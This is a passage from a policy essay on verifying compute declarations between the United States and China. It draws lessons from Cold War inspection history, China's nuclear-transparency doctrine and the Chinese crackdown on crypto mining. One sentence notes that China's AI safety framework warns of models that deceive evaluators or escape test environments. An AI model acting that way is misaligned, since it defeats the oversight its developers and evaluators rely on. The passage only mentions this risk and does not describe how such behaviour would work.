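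Washington could reduce the problem by withholding only the locations and uses of its military and intelligence chips. It would still declare how many there were, so China could add them to the other declared chips and compare the total with sales. The two sides could also agree to cap the number of these excluded chips. Defence officials might object that even the number would reveal how much compute the armed forces and intelligence agencies had, and China could not confirm it without some access to the excluded sites.

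China would expect the same exclusion for its own armed forces and security services. American analysts would have more trouble estimating how much compute China excluded, because they lack reliable sales records for smuggled chips and for many of those made in China. Without a limit on the excluded amount, Beijing could put any cluster it wanted to hide under military control and lawfully leave it out of its declaration.

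## Open and closed societies in Cold War inspection talks

The United States has sometimes asked for exclusions, but for most of the Cold War it wanted more inspection than the Soviet Union would accept. A common explanation is that American society was open and Soviet society was closed. Anyone could learn a lot about American forces from newspapers, congressional hearings and maps, while the Soviet government kept such information secret, so the Americans would learn far more from the same inspection. China makes a similar argument today. The explanation fits much of the Cold War record, but in 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to let American inspectors watch the gates of one of its missile factories, in a city that foreigners could not normally enter.

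### Eisenhower's offer in 1955

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments". Each country would also let the other photograph its territory from the air and take the pictures home to study (Eisenhower, 1955, *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*). He wanted to make a surprise attack harder to prepare. The plan, which became known as Open Skies, didn't require either side to give up any weapons.

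American officials gave the details to a United Nations subcommittee a month later. Boulden (1990), in *Open Skies*, a history of the proposal, describes how the exchange would have worked:

1. Each side would list its land, sea and air forces, with their strength, command structure, equipment and location, and every military plant and installation.
2. The two sides would hand over the same kinds of information at the same time, on an agreed schedule.
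3. Observers on the ground would spot-check the information immediately.
4. Each side would fly its own reconnaissance aircraft over the other's territory as often as it liked, with a representative of the host country on board.

The second step would have stopped either side from collecting the other's data and then withdrawing. A compute declaration would need the same protection.

The plan would have shown the Soviet Union where American forces and factories were, but it left out the designs of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower confirmed this exclusion to his National Security Council a week after the summit, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). Negotiators could draw a similar line for compute, with each side declaring its sites and chips but not its AI models.

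### Why Moscow called it espionage

Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, told the conference that the proposal seemed to have real merit. Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, had more power and disagreed, and he told Eisenhower so at the buffet after the session. His reaction was "100 percent negative", according to *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, by the American diplomat Bohlen (1955). Khrushchev said the plan would only help the two countries' intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had. He also said it would leave both sides' weapons in place and even allow for more.

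Eisenhower replied that Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who was standing with them, would have paid a great many roubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower thought such photographs would also be reassuring in peacetime, because each side could see that the other was not preparing to attack.

Bohlen recorded Khrushchev's objection that both intelligence services would benefit. Khrushchev didn't say that the Americans would benefit more, though this seems likely, since they knew less about the Soviet Union than Moscow knew about them. Later, in August, Bulganin objected instead that aerial photography would not work because both countries were so large that they could hide anything. This is hard to reconcile with the charge of espionage, unless he meant that photographs would reveal factories and airfields but miss whatever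 a government deliberately hid.

In September Bulganin complained to Eisenhower that the plan ignored forces and bases in other countries. The complaint was reasonable, because the United States had many bases abroad from which aircraft could attack. Beijing could make a similar complaint about a compute declaration that left out American companies' overseas data centres.

Khrushchev's son Sergei gave another explanation in American Heritage. He wrote that the Soviet secret was that there was nothing to hide, and that his father feared the West might launch a nuclear strike if it learned how weak the Soviet Union was. Sergei was writing about his own father long afterwards, but his account fits the American assessment at the time that the United States was ahead in most kinds of military power. If he was right, the Western officials who took the refusal as a sign of hidden strength were mistaken.

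Fear of espionage can't have been the only reason for the refusal. In 1956 the United States suggested testing the inspections in an area of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles with no sensitive installations. Andrei Gromyko, speaking for the Soviet Union, objected that the plan still had nothing to do with disarmament. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had said in November 1955 that Moscow would consider aerial photography only in the last stage of disarmament, according to an American chronology published by ICAAD. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the Files*, apparently written after the failed Paris summit of 1960, Khrushchev still insisted that controls must wait for disarmament, after which countries would be "open" and any kind of inspection would be possible.

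### What the Americans wanted

American records don't settle whether Eisenhower expected Moscow to accept. He got the idea from a group of experts who met at the Quantico Marine base in June 1955. According to Boulden, they thought the American military lead might erode within five years and wanted a proposal to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. If it wasn't, the United States could spend heavily to stay ahead.

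Nelson Rockefeller, the presidential assistant who had organised the meeting, also prepared a booklet for Eisenhower called "Psychological Strategy at Geneva". The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955) records that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles objected to the president getting such advice from outside the State Department. Boulden writes that Dulles came to support Open Skies because it offered "drama and substance" at no risk to the United States.

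On the evening before the speech, Eisenhower discussed the plan with his advisers, including the country's most senior military officer. According to a diplomat's account in the State Department's *July 20, 1955* (1955), nobody argued against it, and they mainly debated how to present it. The lack of opposition is surprising, since the plan would let Soviet aircraft photograph every American base, and it may mean that few of them expected Moscow to agree. Dulles (1955) reported that day, in *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, that the British and French had received no warning.

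The National Security Council's discussion a week later is better evidence that Eisenhower was sincere, because he was speaking privately to his own officials. He said the plan's purpose was to end the possibility of a massive surprise attack, and suggested pursuing it even if that meant accepting some of the Soviet inspection proposals. Dulles urged his colleagues not to treat it as a propaganda stunt, but he also considered the summit a success for the West partly because it had put the Soviet Union on the defensive. According to *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan*, a popular account, Eisenhower later said he had known that the Soviets would refuse.

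The two American accounts of Khrushchev's reaction differ. Bohlen noted that Khrushchev was convinced of Eisenhower's sincerity, while Eisenhower told the Council that Khrushchev had called the plan mainly propaganda.

Open Skies most likely appealed to the Americans because they would get the photographs if Moscow accepted and look like the more open side if it refused. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the United States would also gain from proposing an exchange of compute declarations, whether or not China agreed.

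### Three inspections or seven

After Moscow refused Open Skies, the United States used high-flying U-2 aircraft to photograph the Soviet Union without permission. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot one down, which led to the cancellation of a Paris summit that was due to discuss a possible ban on nuclear tests, according to the State Department. In a statement reproduced by Alpha History, Eisenhower called such spying a distasteful but vital necessity. He said that open societies were "the only answer" and that this was why he had proposed Open Skies.

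The main difficulty with a test ban was checking for underground explosions. Instruments could pick up the tremor from a distance but could not always tell a bomb from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes need to visit the site. By early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on the lessons of arms control for AI.

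The extra four inspections might have roughly doubled the chance of catching a secret test. Suppose that instruments record 70 suspicious tremors in a year and that five of them are secret tests. If inspectors pick sites at random, three visits have about a 20% chance of catching at least one test, and seven have about a 42% chance. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Whether a 42% chance is enough depends on how much a few secret tests would help a country that cheated and how badly it would suffer if caught.

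Daley therefore describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. Neither came directly from the science. The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so compromising on five visits would not have produced a treaty. They would still have had to agree, for instance, on how large an area inspectors could search and what equipment they could bring. Three thorough visits might reveal more than seven restricted ones, including more about nearby military sites.

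American opponents of a nuclear test ban made compromise harder. Drawing on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's work on nuclear verification, Daley describes an argument over tests in large underground caves, which would muffle the tremor. This was a real way to cheat, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice. Opponents made the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and argued that any remaining risk was unacceptable. Supporters pointed to how hard it would be to dig a big enough cave unnoticed and to the consequences of being caught.

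The treaty that the two countries signed later in 1963 avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could largely monitor from outside the other's territory. An international Group of Scientific Experts later spent two decades developing and testing methods that became part of the verification system for a full ban.

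Washington and Beijing could reach a similar compromise on compute by limiting only large data centres that satellites can see and leaving small sites and the use of chips for later. But a limited agreement might lead companies to move their most sensitive work to whatever it left out.

### Two factories, one treaty

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the first American-Soviet treaty with extensive on-site inspections was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side could visit the other's bases, watch its missiles being destroyed and keep inspectors outside one of its factories around the clock.

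The Americans chose the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, a state factory near the Ural Mountains that had made the banned SS-20 missile. The choice of an American site was more awkward, because the United States had no comparable missile assembly plant. For such cases, the *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (State Department, 1987) provided for monitoring a former production plant that both sides agreed on.

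They settled on Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, part of a private company's complex near Salt Lake City. It had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, the main American missile covered by the ban. One chapter of the inspection agency's official history, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, says that Washington designated the plant for reciprocity, while another says that the Soviet Union chose it. Both may be true, if Washington offered the plant and Moscow accepted.

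| | Votkinsk, Soviet Union | Magna, Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The state | Hercules, a private company |
| Banned missile | SS-20 | Pershing II (motors only) |
| Production when monitoring began | SS-25, a permitted long-range missile | No Pershing II motors since June 1987 |
| Limit on inspectors | 30 Americans | 30 Soviets |
| Main checks | Vehicles and railcars leaving; eight opened missile canisters a year | Every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile |
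| End of monitoring under the treaty | 31 May 2001 | 31 May 2001 |

The staffing limits and end date come from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The first Soviet team, 22 men led by Colonel Anatoly Samarin, reached Utah on 2 July 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. State and city representatives, reporters and local residents met them at the airport. Lifflander's *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (2012) puts the number at 30 and the month as June, perhaps because he used the treaty's limit and the date it took effect.

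The Americans at Votkinsk had the harder job because the plant still made the SS-25, and an SS-20 might leave in an SS-25's canister. They could patrol the perimeter, watch the exits and inspect railcars. Because of this risk, they could also pick a missile at random eight times a year and have the end of its canister opened. If the plant shipped 80 missiles a year, each would have a one-in-ten chance of inspection, and inspectors would be likely to pick at least one missile from a large banned batch. The Americans also used X-ray equipment to look inside containers without opening them.

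The treaty required much less of Hercules. Inspectors watched the fence and gates of one plant within a larger complex, and that plant had stopped making the banned motors a year before they came. They did not need to see a production line, so Hercules could protect its manufacturing methods while the US government proved that no banned missiles were leaving. Hercules was also a military supplier and had good reason to cooperate with the government, its main customer. Cloud companies have many other customers, so Washington would have less influence over them.

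The treatment of inspectors at each factory, one state-owned and one private, affected their treatment at the other. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how their inspectors were being treated at Magna, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Two American colonels who ran the Votkinsk mission, Englund and Connell, often flew to Utah on their trips home to find out. Soviet officials could respond to problems at Magna by making life difficult for the Americans at Votkinsk, so Washington had to answer for what happened at a private company's plant. Under a compute agreement, a dispute between Chinese inspectors and Amazon over access to a data hall could quickly lead to delays for American inspectors in China.

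Monitoring the gates would work less well at a data centre. Inspectors could count the chips going in and out, but the products of computing leave through fibre-optic cables. A chip factory is more like Votkinsk, because inspectors at the gates could count what it ships. But manufacturers in Taiwan make most of the advanced American AI chips, so the American counterpart to a Chinese factory might be in Taiwan, and the authorities there would have to consent.

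Monitoring under the INF Treaty ended at both plants 13 years after the treaty took effect, although the ban had no end date. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, a treaty on long-range missiles. From at least 2013 the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, and it withdrew in 2019. Inspectors at Votkinsk might not have prevented the dispute, because Russia could have made the disputed missile elsewhere.

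### Who gives up more

Equal inspections reveal more about a closed state than an open one, because much of what inspectors would learn in the open state is already public. Suppose each state has 100 military sites, and its rival already knows the locations of 80 in the open state but only 20 in the closed one. If each lets the other see everything, the open state reveals 20 new locations and the closed state reveals 80, which also makes the closed state easier to attack. Daley credits the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman with the broader argument that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance also exposes military weaknesses.

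The same numbers also support the opposite argument. The closed state has 80 secret sites to bargain with, while the open state has only 20, because its press, legislature and companies have already made the rest public. If the open state wants to see the closed state's 80 sites, it has to offer something besides information, such as cuts in its own weapons.

These arguments are compatible. The first compares how much information each side would lose in a deal, and the second concerns what each side must concede to get one. A closed state can therefore lose more by being inspected and still have the stronger bargaining position if its rival badly wants to see inside.

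Both arguments partly fit the Open Skies episode. Khrushchev objected to espionage, and Moscow kept asking for disarmament in return for inspection. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* argued that America's deep commitment to the idea had given the Russians "a valuable bargaining asset" in negotiations.

By 1957 Moscow was itself offering aerial inspection of some Soviet territory. The CIA's *Intelligence Appraisal of the Soviet Aerial Inspection Proposal of 26 April* (1957) shows that American officials preparing for talks asked the agency which areas would be "more equitable from an intelligence viewpoint". So they were judging inspection partly as a way to gather intelligence, much as Khrushchev had said.

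However, the United States was not equally open about everything. Nathan Twining, the head of the Air Force, took nearly the opposite view to the first argument in a memorandum advising Eisenhower about visits between the two countries' armed forces. Twining wrote in *Report From the Chief of Staff of the United States Air Force* that Soviet visitors would undoubtedly learn useful things about American techniques and equipment, while the Americans would gain only if Moscow could be persuaded to "raise the curtain". Americans published the locations of many bases but kept their technology secret. A closed state could also control what visitors saw on a guided tour much more easily than what an aircraft photographed.

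The same distinction matters for compute. American data centres are often easy to find, but their customers, network designs and AI models are valuable secrets. A declaration of sites would reveal more new information about China than about the United States, while inspections inside data centres might well reveal more about the United States.

The test-ban talks fit the arguments less well. Khrushchev's offer of three inspections showed that he was willing to give up some secrecy, and the United States having fewer secrets to protect can't explain why it wanted seven. Domestic politics is a better explanation. Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, so opponents could use doubts about detection to demand more inspection. In this respect openness made the United States demand more in the negotiations, because officials had to defend the remaining uncertainty in public.

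The INF Treaty was unequal in the way the first argument predicts. American inspectors watched a working missile factory in a closed city, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant that had stopped making the weapon the treaty banned. By its own count, also published by the Federation of American Scientists, the inspection agency carried out 452 inspections and escorted 270 foreign teams, not counting the permanent monitoring. The numbers differ partly because the Soviet Union had more missiles to destroy. But Moscow accepted the deal and, as the second argument would suggest, received more than information, since the United States gave up the Pershing II.

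### What had changed by 1987

The Soviet Union was still a one-party state in 1987, and Votkinsk was still closed to foreigners, so the political system alone can't explain why Moscow had refused inspections before. One obvious change was that Gorbachev had come to power in 1985. He wanted better relations with the West and was willing to reveal more to get them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Moscow agreed in principle to intrusive on-site inspection around the time of the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, and in February 1987 it offered a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles. By July it had agreed in principle to exchange data, let inspectors watch missiles being destroyed and open its stocks and facilities to them.

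Satellites had also reduced the value of Soviet secrets. Both countries began flying reconnaissance satellites in the early 1960s and chose not to shoot down each other's. As another article in American Heritage argues, they had in effect accepted Open Skies without signing anything. By 1987 a list of missile bases would have given American targeters far less new information than in 1955. But satellites can't explain the timing of the INF Treaty, because both sides had been using them for more than 20 years.

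The 1987 INF Treaty also combined inspection with disarmament, eliminating a whole class of missiles on both sides. Khrushchev had objected that Open Skies offered inspection without disarmament. The Pershing II could reach Soviet territory from West Germany within minutes, so Moscow had a strong interest in verifying that the Americans destroyed it. The Soviet Union was also much stronger than in 1955 and had less reason to fear that inspectors would discover its weakness.

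These changes probably all contributed, but it is hard to say how much each mattered. A more cautious leader might have refused even a favourable treaty, and Gorbachev would have found inspection harder to justify if the United States had given up nothing. American attitudes also changed. In 2001, the year the last Soviet-era inspection rights at Magna ended, the United States rejected the biological weapons protocol, partly out of concern about what inspectors might learn in American companies and defence laboratories.

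## China's argument that transparency favours the stronger side

Chinese officials and scholars object to disclosure on grounds similar to Khrushchev's, but more systematic. They argue that when two unequal countries reveal the same facts about their weapons, the stronger one learns how to attack and the weaker one loses some of its protection. China owns far less compute than the United States, so the same reasoning could make it reluctant to declare its chips. But Beijing doesn't appear to have publicly applied the argument to compute and, unlike Washington, it regularly publishes a national total.

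### The official position on nuclear weapons

China first set out its position in a 1991 paper for the United Nations, according to a chapter by the nuclear strategy scholar Wu Riqiang in a book from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. China argued that transparency should improve international security without making any country less secure. In 1993 Peng Qingyuan, a Chinese legislator, said that the countries with the largest and most advanced arsenals should be the first to disclose what they had and where. In 2009 Major General Qian Lihua of the defence ministry said that openness about strategic intent mattered most.

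China's position has changed little since. In May 2025, at a meeting on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, American delegates said that the United States had disclosed the size of its arsenal twice in four years. China's reply, in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement on Strengthening the Review Process Specific Issues at the 3rd Session* (2025), was that identical duties for all nuclear powers "would only reinforce the strategic advantages of some countries" and that China "doesn't have over 5,000 nuclear weapons to display".

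China gave a fuller account that November in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), its first white paper on arms control in 20 years. It wrote that each country should decide voluntarily how open to be, and that openness about intentions and policies was the most useful kind at present. It cited its promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the best example. In its *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), China asked the treaty's members to endorse the view that no transparency measure suits every country.

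In these recent papers Beijing wants the countries with the largest arsenals to make cuts first, which goes further than Peng's demand that they disclose first. If China took the same position on compute, an American offer to publish a full list of data centres might not be enough to get a Chinese list in return.

### How uncertainty protects a small arsenal

Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, explained the military reasoning. China relies on what he calls first-strike uncertainty, meaning the chance that a country which attacked China's nuclear forces would still suffer retaliation. Together with his Carnegie chapter, the argument runs as follows:

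1. A small force can't rely on numbers to survive an attack, so its owner hides the weapons and makes some of them mobile.
2. An attacker who isn't sure of destroying every weapon will hesitate, because even one survivor could destroy a city.
3. Exact numbers and locations would remove some of the attacker's doubt.
4. A country with thousands of weapons can safely publish such facts, because enough of its weapons would survive anyway.
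5. The stronger side should therefore reveal more, while the weaker side explains its intentions and stays vague about its holdings.

Suppose an attacker has located 20 missiles. If the attacker knows that the other side has exactly 20, a surprise attack might destroy them all. If the total could be anything from 20 to 30, as many as ten might survive.

Concealment can work even against a much stronger opponent. Wu noted that the United States and its allies carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991, with no evidence that they destroyed a single mobile launcher. The American scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press gave uncertainty less weight and argued that the United States could destroy China's whole force. Wu replied that they had assumed perfect intelligence. He agreed that a slight doubt might not deter an attacker, but didn't try to calculate how much doubt would.

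How open a country can be about its nuclear weapons depends on how hard they are to destroy, as well as how many it has. Britain and France also have small arsenals, but each always keeps at least one quiet submarine at sea, so they can publish their missile numbers without much risk. When Wu wrote his Carnegie chapter, about a decade ago, China couldn't build submarines that quiet. Li Bin, another Chinese arms control scholar, expected that as China's weapons became harder to destroy, it would still hide their locations but have less reason to hide their number.

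### Worst-case estimates and a growing arsenal

Secrecy can lead a rival to assume the worst. Some US officials have concluded that China has abandoned its no-first-use promise and wants as many nuclear weapons as the United States, according to *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), a paper from the Center for Global Security Research at an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The paper treats these conclusions as possible but not necessarily the most likely.

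Wu replied to earlier claims of this kind that outsiders could calculate an upper limit on China's arsenal. A team at Georgetown University had estimated it at 3,000 warheads, and a Russian author at 1,600 to 1,800, although China had produced only enough nuclear material for a few hundred. But Wu admitted that inflated estimates led some foreign scholars to oppose further cuts in their own countries' arsenals. The secrecy therefore hurt China even when the estimates were wrong. Analysts can set a similar limit on China's compute from chip production and imports, though smuggling makes it much looser.

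China's arsenal has also grown. The Strategist's *Want an explanation for China's nuclear build-up?* puts it at around 600 warheads, after several decades at about 300. Wu had recommended in his Carnegie chapter that Beijing publish an upper limit of 300 or 500 warheads. China would since have exceeded either limit.

By Li's reasoning, a larger and better protected force should have made it easier for Beijing to publish a number. The white paper was Beijing's first statement on nuclear policy since the rapid expansion became public, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the “new era”*. It contained neither a number nor a plan for how far the expansion would go. That suggests Chinese secrecy has causes besides the weakness of the force.

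Chinese officials could reply that 600 warheads is still far below 5,000, and that American missile defences might stop the few missiles that survived an attack. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, reports that Chinese analysts have long given missile defence as a main reason for China's nuclear expansion. He warns that sudden openness might be a bad sign, because it could mean China was giving up its defensive posture. But he sees a chance, as Wu argued in a 2025 article, that greater confidence in the survival of its weapons will make Beijing more willing to discuss ways of reducing nuclear risks.

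The hardest objection for Beijing to answer is that nobody can verify intentions. A government can change its policy overnight or lie about it, while building a large missile force takes years. Chinese scholars respond that weapons alone are a poor guide to danger, since the United States worries about North Korea's nuclear weapons but not Britain's. They also point out that China mastered the neutron bomb in the 1980s and never deployed it.

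These replies show that capabilities don't prove hostile intent, but give a rival no way to check that the intent is friendly. China's practice of keeping its missiles off alert in peacetime used to provide some evidence for its no-first-use promise. But Beijing wrote in the white paper that it was improving its early warning and rapid response, which weakens this evidence.

Some of the secrecy is habit. Wu's example is the headquarters of China's missile forces, which appeared on no map even though foreign leaders had visited it several times. He wanted Beijing to classify less and to declassify secrets automatically when their classification period ended. Another Chinese scholar, Yang Chengjun, thought that excessive secrecy showed a lack of confidence. An American promise not to misuse a compute declaration might ease a strategic fear, but it would do little about officials who classify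 things out of habit.

### Inspections that China accepts

China has been more open where disclosure doesn't expose a military weakness. In the white paper, Beijing claims to have declared more industrial sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention than any other country, and to have received more inspections. By the end of 2024 inspectors had made 701 visits, 508 of them to civilian industrial sites. The high number partly reflects the size of China's chemical industry, but after so many visits, Chinese officials and companies also know how to host foreign inspectors.

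Wu writes that the United States emphasised on-site inspections during the chemical talks, while China wanted tighter limits on them. These positions reversed once the treaty was complete, when the US Senate added restrictions and the Chinese government and companies welcomed inspectors. Chinese caution at the start of compute negotiations might therefore not last, although compute inspections are more likely than chemical ones to reveal something that helps Washington tighten its chip sanctions.

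In the 1980s and 1990s, when relations were better, China showed American visitors almost all of its nuclear weapons research facilities and its test sites. According to Wu, the Chinese hosts knew that some of the visitors were intelligence officers. The exchanges stopped after a congressional report in 1999 accused China of stealing American warhead designs, which Beijing denied. Wu concludes that China's openness about its nuclear weapons has depended largely on the level of trust between the two countries. Beijing officially goes further and says that trust has to come before transparency. The visits also gave the United States a lot of information about Chinese weapons, and Chinese officials may now see that as a reason not to repeat them.

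### What changes when the asset is chips

Hiding part of a nuclear force can protect a country much better than hiding part of its compute. One hidden missile out of 20 may be enough to deter an attack, but hiding one of 20 equal data centres protects only 5% of a country's compute. Large data centres are also harder to hide than missiles, because they can't move and satellites can spot them.

An enemy could bomb a data centre or its power lines in wartime, and its hackers could attack the software in peacetime. A declaration that named the chips and network equipment at each site would make such attacks easier to plan. Disclosing the addresses of the largest sites would help an attacker less, since foreign intelligence agencies probably know most of them already.

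Sanctions are the closest equivalent to a first strike, but they require different information. To block the next delivery, American officials need the name of the buyer, the chip designer or the factory, not the location of chips already delivered. For compute, the most sensitive facts are therefore likely to be the names of suppliers, whereas for missiles they are numbers and locations. Sanctions also work slowly, because chips already in China keep running while newer ones elsewhere overtake them.

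Uncertainty may also hurt the weaker side. Wu argues that when two nuclear powers are unsure about each other's forces, each tends to overestimate the other's ability to retaliate, which makes both more cautious. But if American officials overestimated China's compute, they would have more reason to build faster or tighten export controls than to be cautious. An underestimate wouldn't necessarily help China either, because supporters of export controls could present it as proof that the controls were working.

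### Why Beijing publishes its total

China publishes its compute total but not its number of warheads, although it is behind the United States by a similar ratio in both. At the end of 2025 its official compute total was equal to about 1.6 million H100s, while five American companies owned about 14 million H100-equivalents, a ratio of roughly one to nine. China has 600 warheads and the United States has more than 5,000. If relative strength decided what China disclosed, it should be equally secretive about compute and warheads.

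One possible explanation is that China advertises the scale of its compute but withholds facts that a rival could use against it. Wu makes a similar distinction for nuclear weapons in his Carnegie chapter. The first two columns below give his view, and the other two apply it to compute by analogy.

| Nuclear information | Effect of disclosure on China's deterrent | Closest equivalent for compute | Does China publish it? |
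|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size of the arsenal | Harmless or useful | National total in EFLOPS | Yes, quarterly in 2026 |
| Names and tests of new missiles | Useful as a signal | New chips and large clusters | Often |
| Exact number of weapons | Harmful | Number of chips of each model | No national count |
| Storage and deployment sites | Harmful | List of all large sites | Only some sites |
| Accuracy and guidance systems | Harmful, because rivals could design countermeasures | Chip maker and supplier at each site | Sometimes left out |

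The argument that transparency favours the stronger side fits what Chinese sources publish fairly well, with some exceptions. Huawei publishes plans for its AI chips, and smaller chip makers tell investors how many they have sold. Chinese sources are most likely to leave out which company supplied the chips at a particular site, as they did for LineShine and the Zhengzhou cluster. They also publish little about military use, but this is weak evidence for a special Chinese doctrine, since the Pentagon would probably keep the same information secret.

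The supercomputers that Chinese institutions kept off the Top500 list were probably among the fastest in the world. A country that hides only its weaknesses would have publicised them. Fear of sanctions explains the decision better than weakness does, and it could also explain why Beijing is comfortable publishing a total that names no supplier.

But the civilian economic agencies that collect the totals may publish them for reasons unrelated to strategy. Such agencies routinely publish output figures and targets, while the armed forces treat most things as secret. Local officials also want credit for what they have built. This explanation could be tested once the agencies' new standards give them consistent data. They might then publish a national breakdown by chip maker if they are only following habit, but they won't if they are deliberately protecting suppliers.

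Beijing could also use the published total in negotiations, as evidence that China is well behind and that the United States should therefore accept a limit on compute first. China makes this argument about nuclear weapons but has so far not made it about compute.

### Chinese statements on AI since 2025

Beijing has said little about how to verify an AI agreement. In the white paper's section on military AI, it called for human control over weapons and for international rules that every country could join. It objected to "deliberately created sci-tech barriers", which presumably include American chip controls, and promised not to enter an AI arms race. Elsewhere, it supported verification for biological weapons and for a ban on making nuclear material for weapons, but didn't mention verification for AI. The omission may only mean that talks on AI are at an earlier stage.

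Chinese officials have been equally vague about slowing AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that companies slow their work if safeguards fell behind, and that AI laboratories host outside evaluators. He also wanted to block chip sales to China. When Reuters asked about this on 14 September, a foreign ministry spokesman said that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

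Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that this was a response to Amodei's framing of the issue, not a position on any particular way of slowing down. He expected Beijing to weigh the safety benefits and the competitive effects of a proposal that also protected the American lead. Chinese scholars make a similar argument about nuclear transparency, but Zhao was speaking for himself and Beijing hasn't made the comparison.

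Zhao also explained that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but current rules give independent evaluators no continuing access to a laboratory during model development. The latest version of China's AI safety framework, which is non-binding guidance, recommends that developers check safety during training and warns of models that deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments. American negotiators who wanted outside inspectors in Chinese laboratories would therefore be asking for more than Chinese rules now require.

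The public record on reciprocity consists mostly of general statements. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), published by the state-run China Daily, reports that Xi told Trump during a September visit to Washington that the two countries might compete but could cooperate even more, and called for joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI. The more specific ideas in the article come from American experts. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested "selective sharing", in which each side would start by sharing limited information about incidents instead of negotiating detailed disclosure rules. That is close to the voluntary approach Beijing prefers for nuclear weapons.

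The two governments have had trouble agreeing on what kind of talks to hold. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the United States sent technical experts to an AI meeting in Geneva in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Wu had described a similar difference in nuclear talks, where Chinese officials want to settle the overall relationship first and Americans prefer to build trust through practical steps. One meeting is weak evidence. But compute negotiators could have the same problem if the Americans brought a draft table of data centres and the Chinese wanted to discuss export controls first.

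Chinese experts' suggestions are an uncertain guide to what Beijing will accept. Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that experts can advise the government within political limits but can't put independent pressure on it, and that it enters negotiations with a more unified position than Washington. Wu's proposal to publish an upper limit on nuclear warheads has had no visible effect after about ten years, which also supports some caution.

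Some American experts doubt that a formal agreement is realistic yet. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the Brookings event that arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI, partly because negotiators lacked the data they needed. Compute declarations would supply some of that data, but China will want more trust before making them if it follows its nuclear doctrine.

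## Cryptocurrency mining as a test of enforcement in both countries

To keep a promise about compute, each government would have to make private owners of hardware follow orders. Both have tried this with cryptocurrency miners, who run large numbers of computers and often avoid drawing attention to them. In 2021 China ordered its miners to shut down, and in 2024 the United States ordered some of its miners to report their electricity use. The American order required much less but lasted only a month. The Chinese order is still in force, though a good deal of mining has continued.

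### The Chinese ban

Bitcoin miners earn new coins by running machines that make enormous numbers of guesses at the answer to a mathematical puzzle. The machines can't train AI models, but like AI chips, they are installed by the thousand and use a lot of electricity.

In May 2021 a committee of China's cabinet called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, and the main mining provinces acted within weeks. On 18 June officials in Sichuan, where miners used cheap hydropower, gave power companies two days to cut off 26 suspected mines. Cutting off the power was an effective way to enforce the ban because it required neither the miners' cooperation nor a court's permission.

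National rules followed in September, when China's economic planning commission, the central bank and nine other agencies issued a notice on mining (China Justice Observer, 2021, *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities*). The notice prohibited new mines and made the ban on them a criterion for judging how well governments were saving energy (Xinhua, 2021, *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining*). Local officials therefore had a career reason to enforce it. In November the commission said it would concentrate on industrial-scale mines and state-owned organisations, and would consider punitive prices for miners who used cheap household electricity (Ouyang, 2021, *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway*).

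Mines were harder to find than to ban. Huanqiu reported that some had posed as cloud computing businesses or data centres to avoid supervision. In 2022, a year after the power cuts in Sichuan, officials in Shanghai, one of China's best-run cities, were still asking data centres whether they had miners inside. The city's economic commission told every data centre operator to check its own sites, stop any mining by its customers and sign a pledge by 25 June. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit records.

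### Down to zero and back

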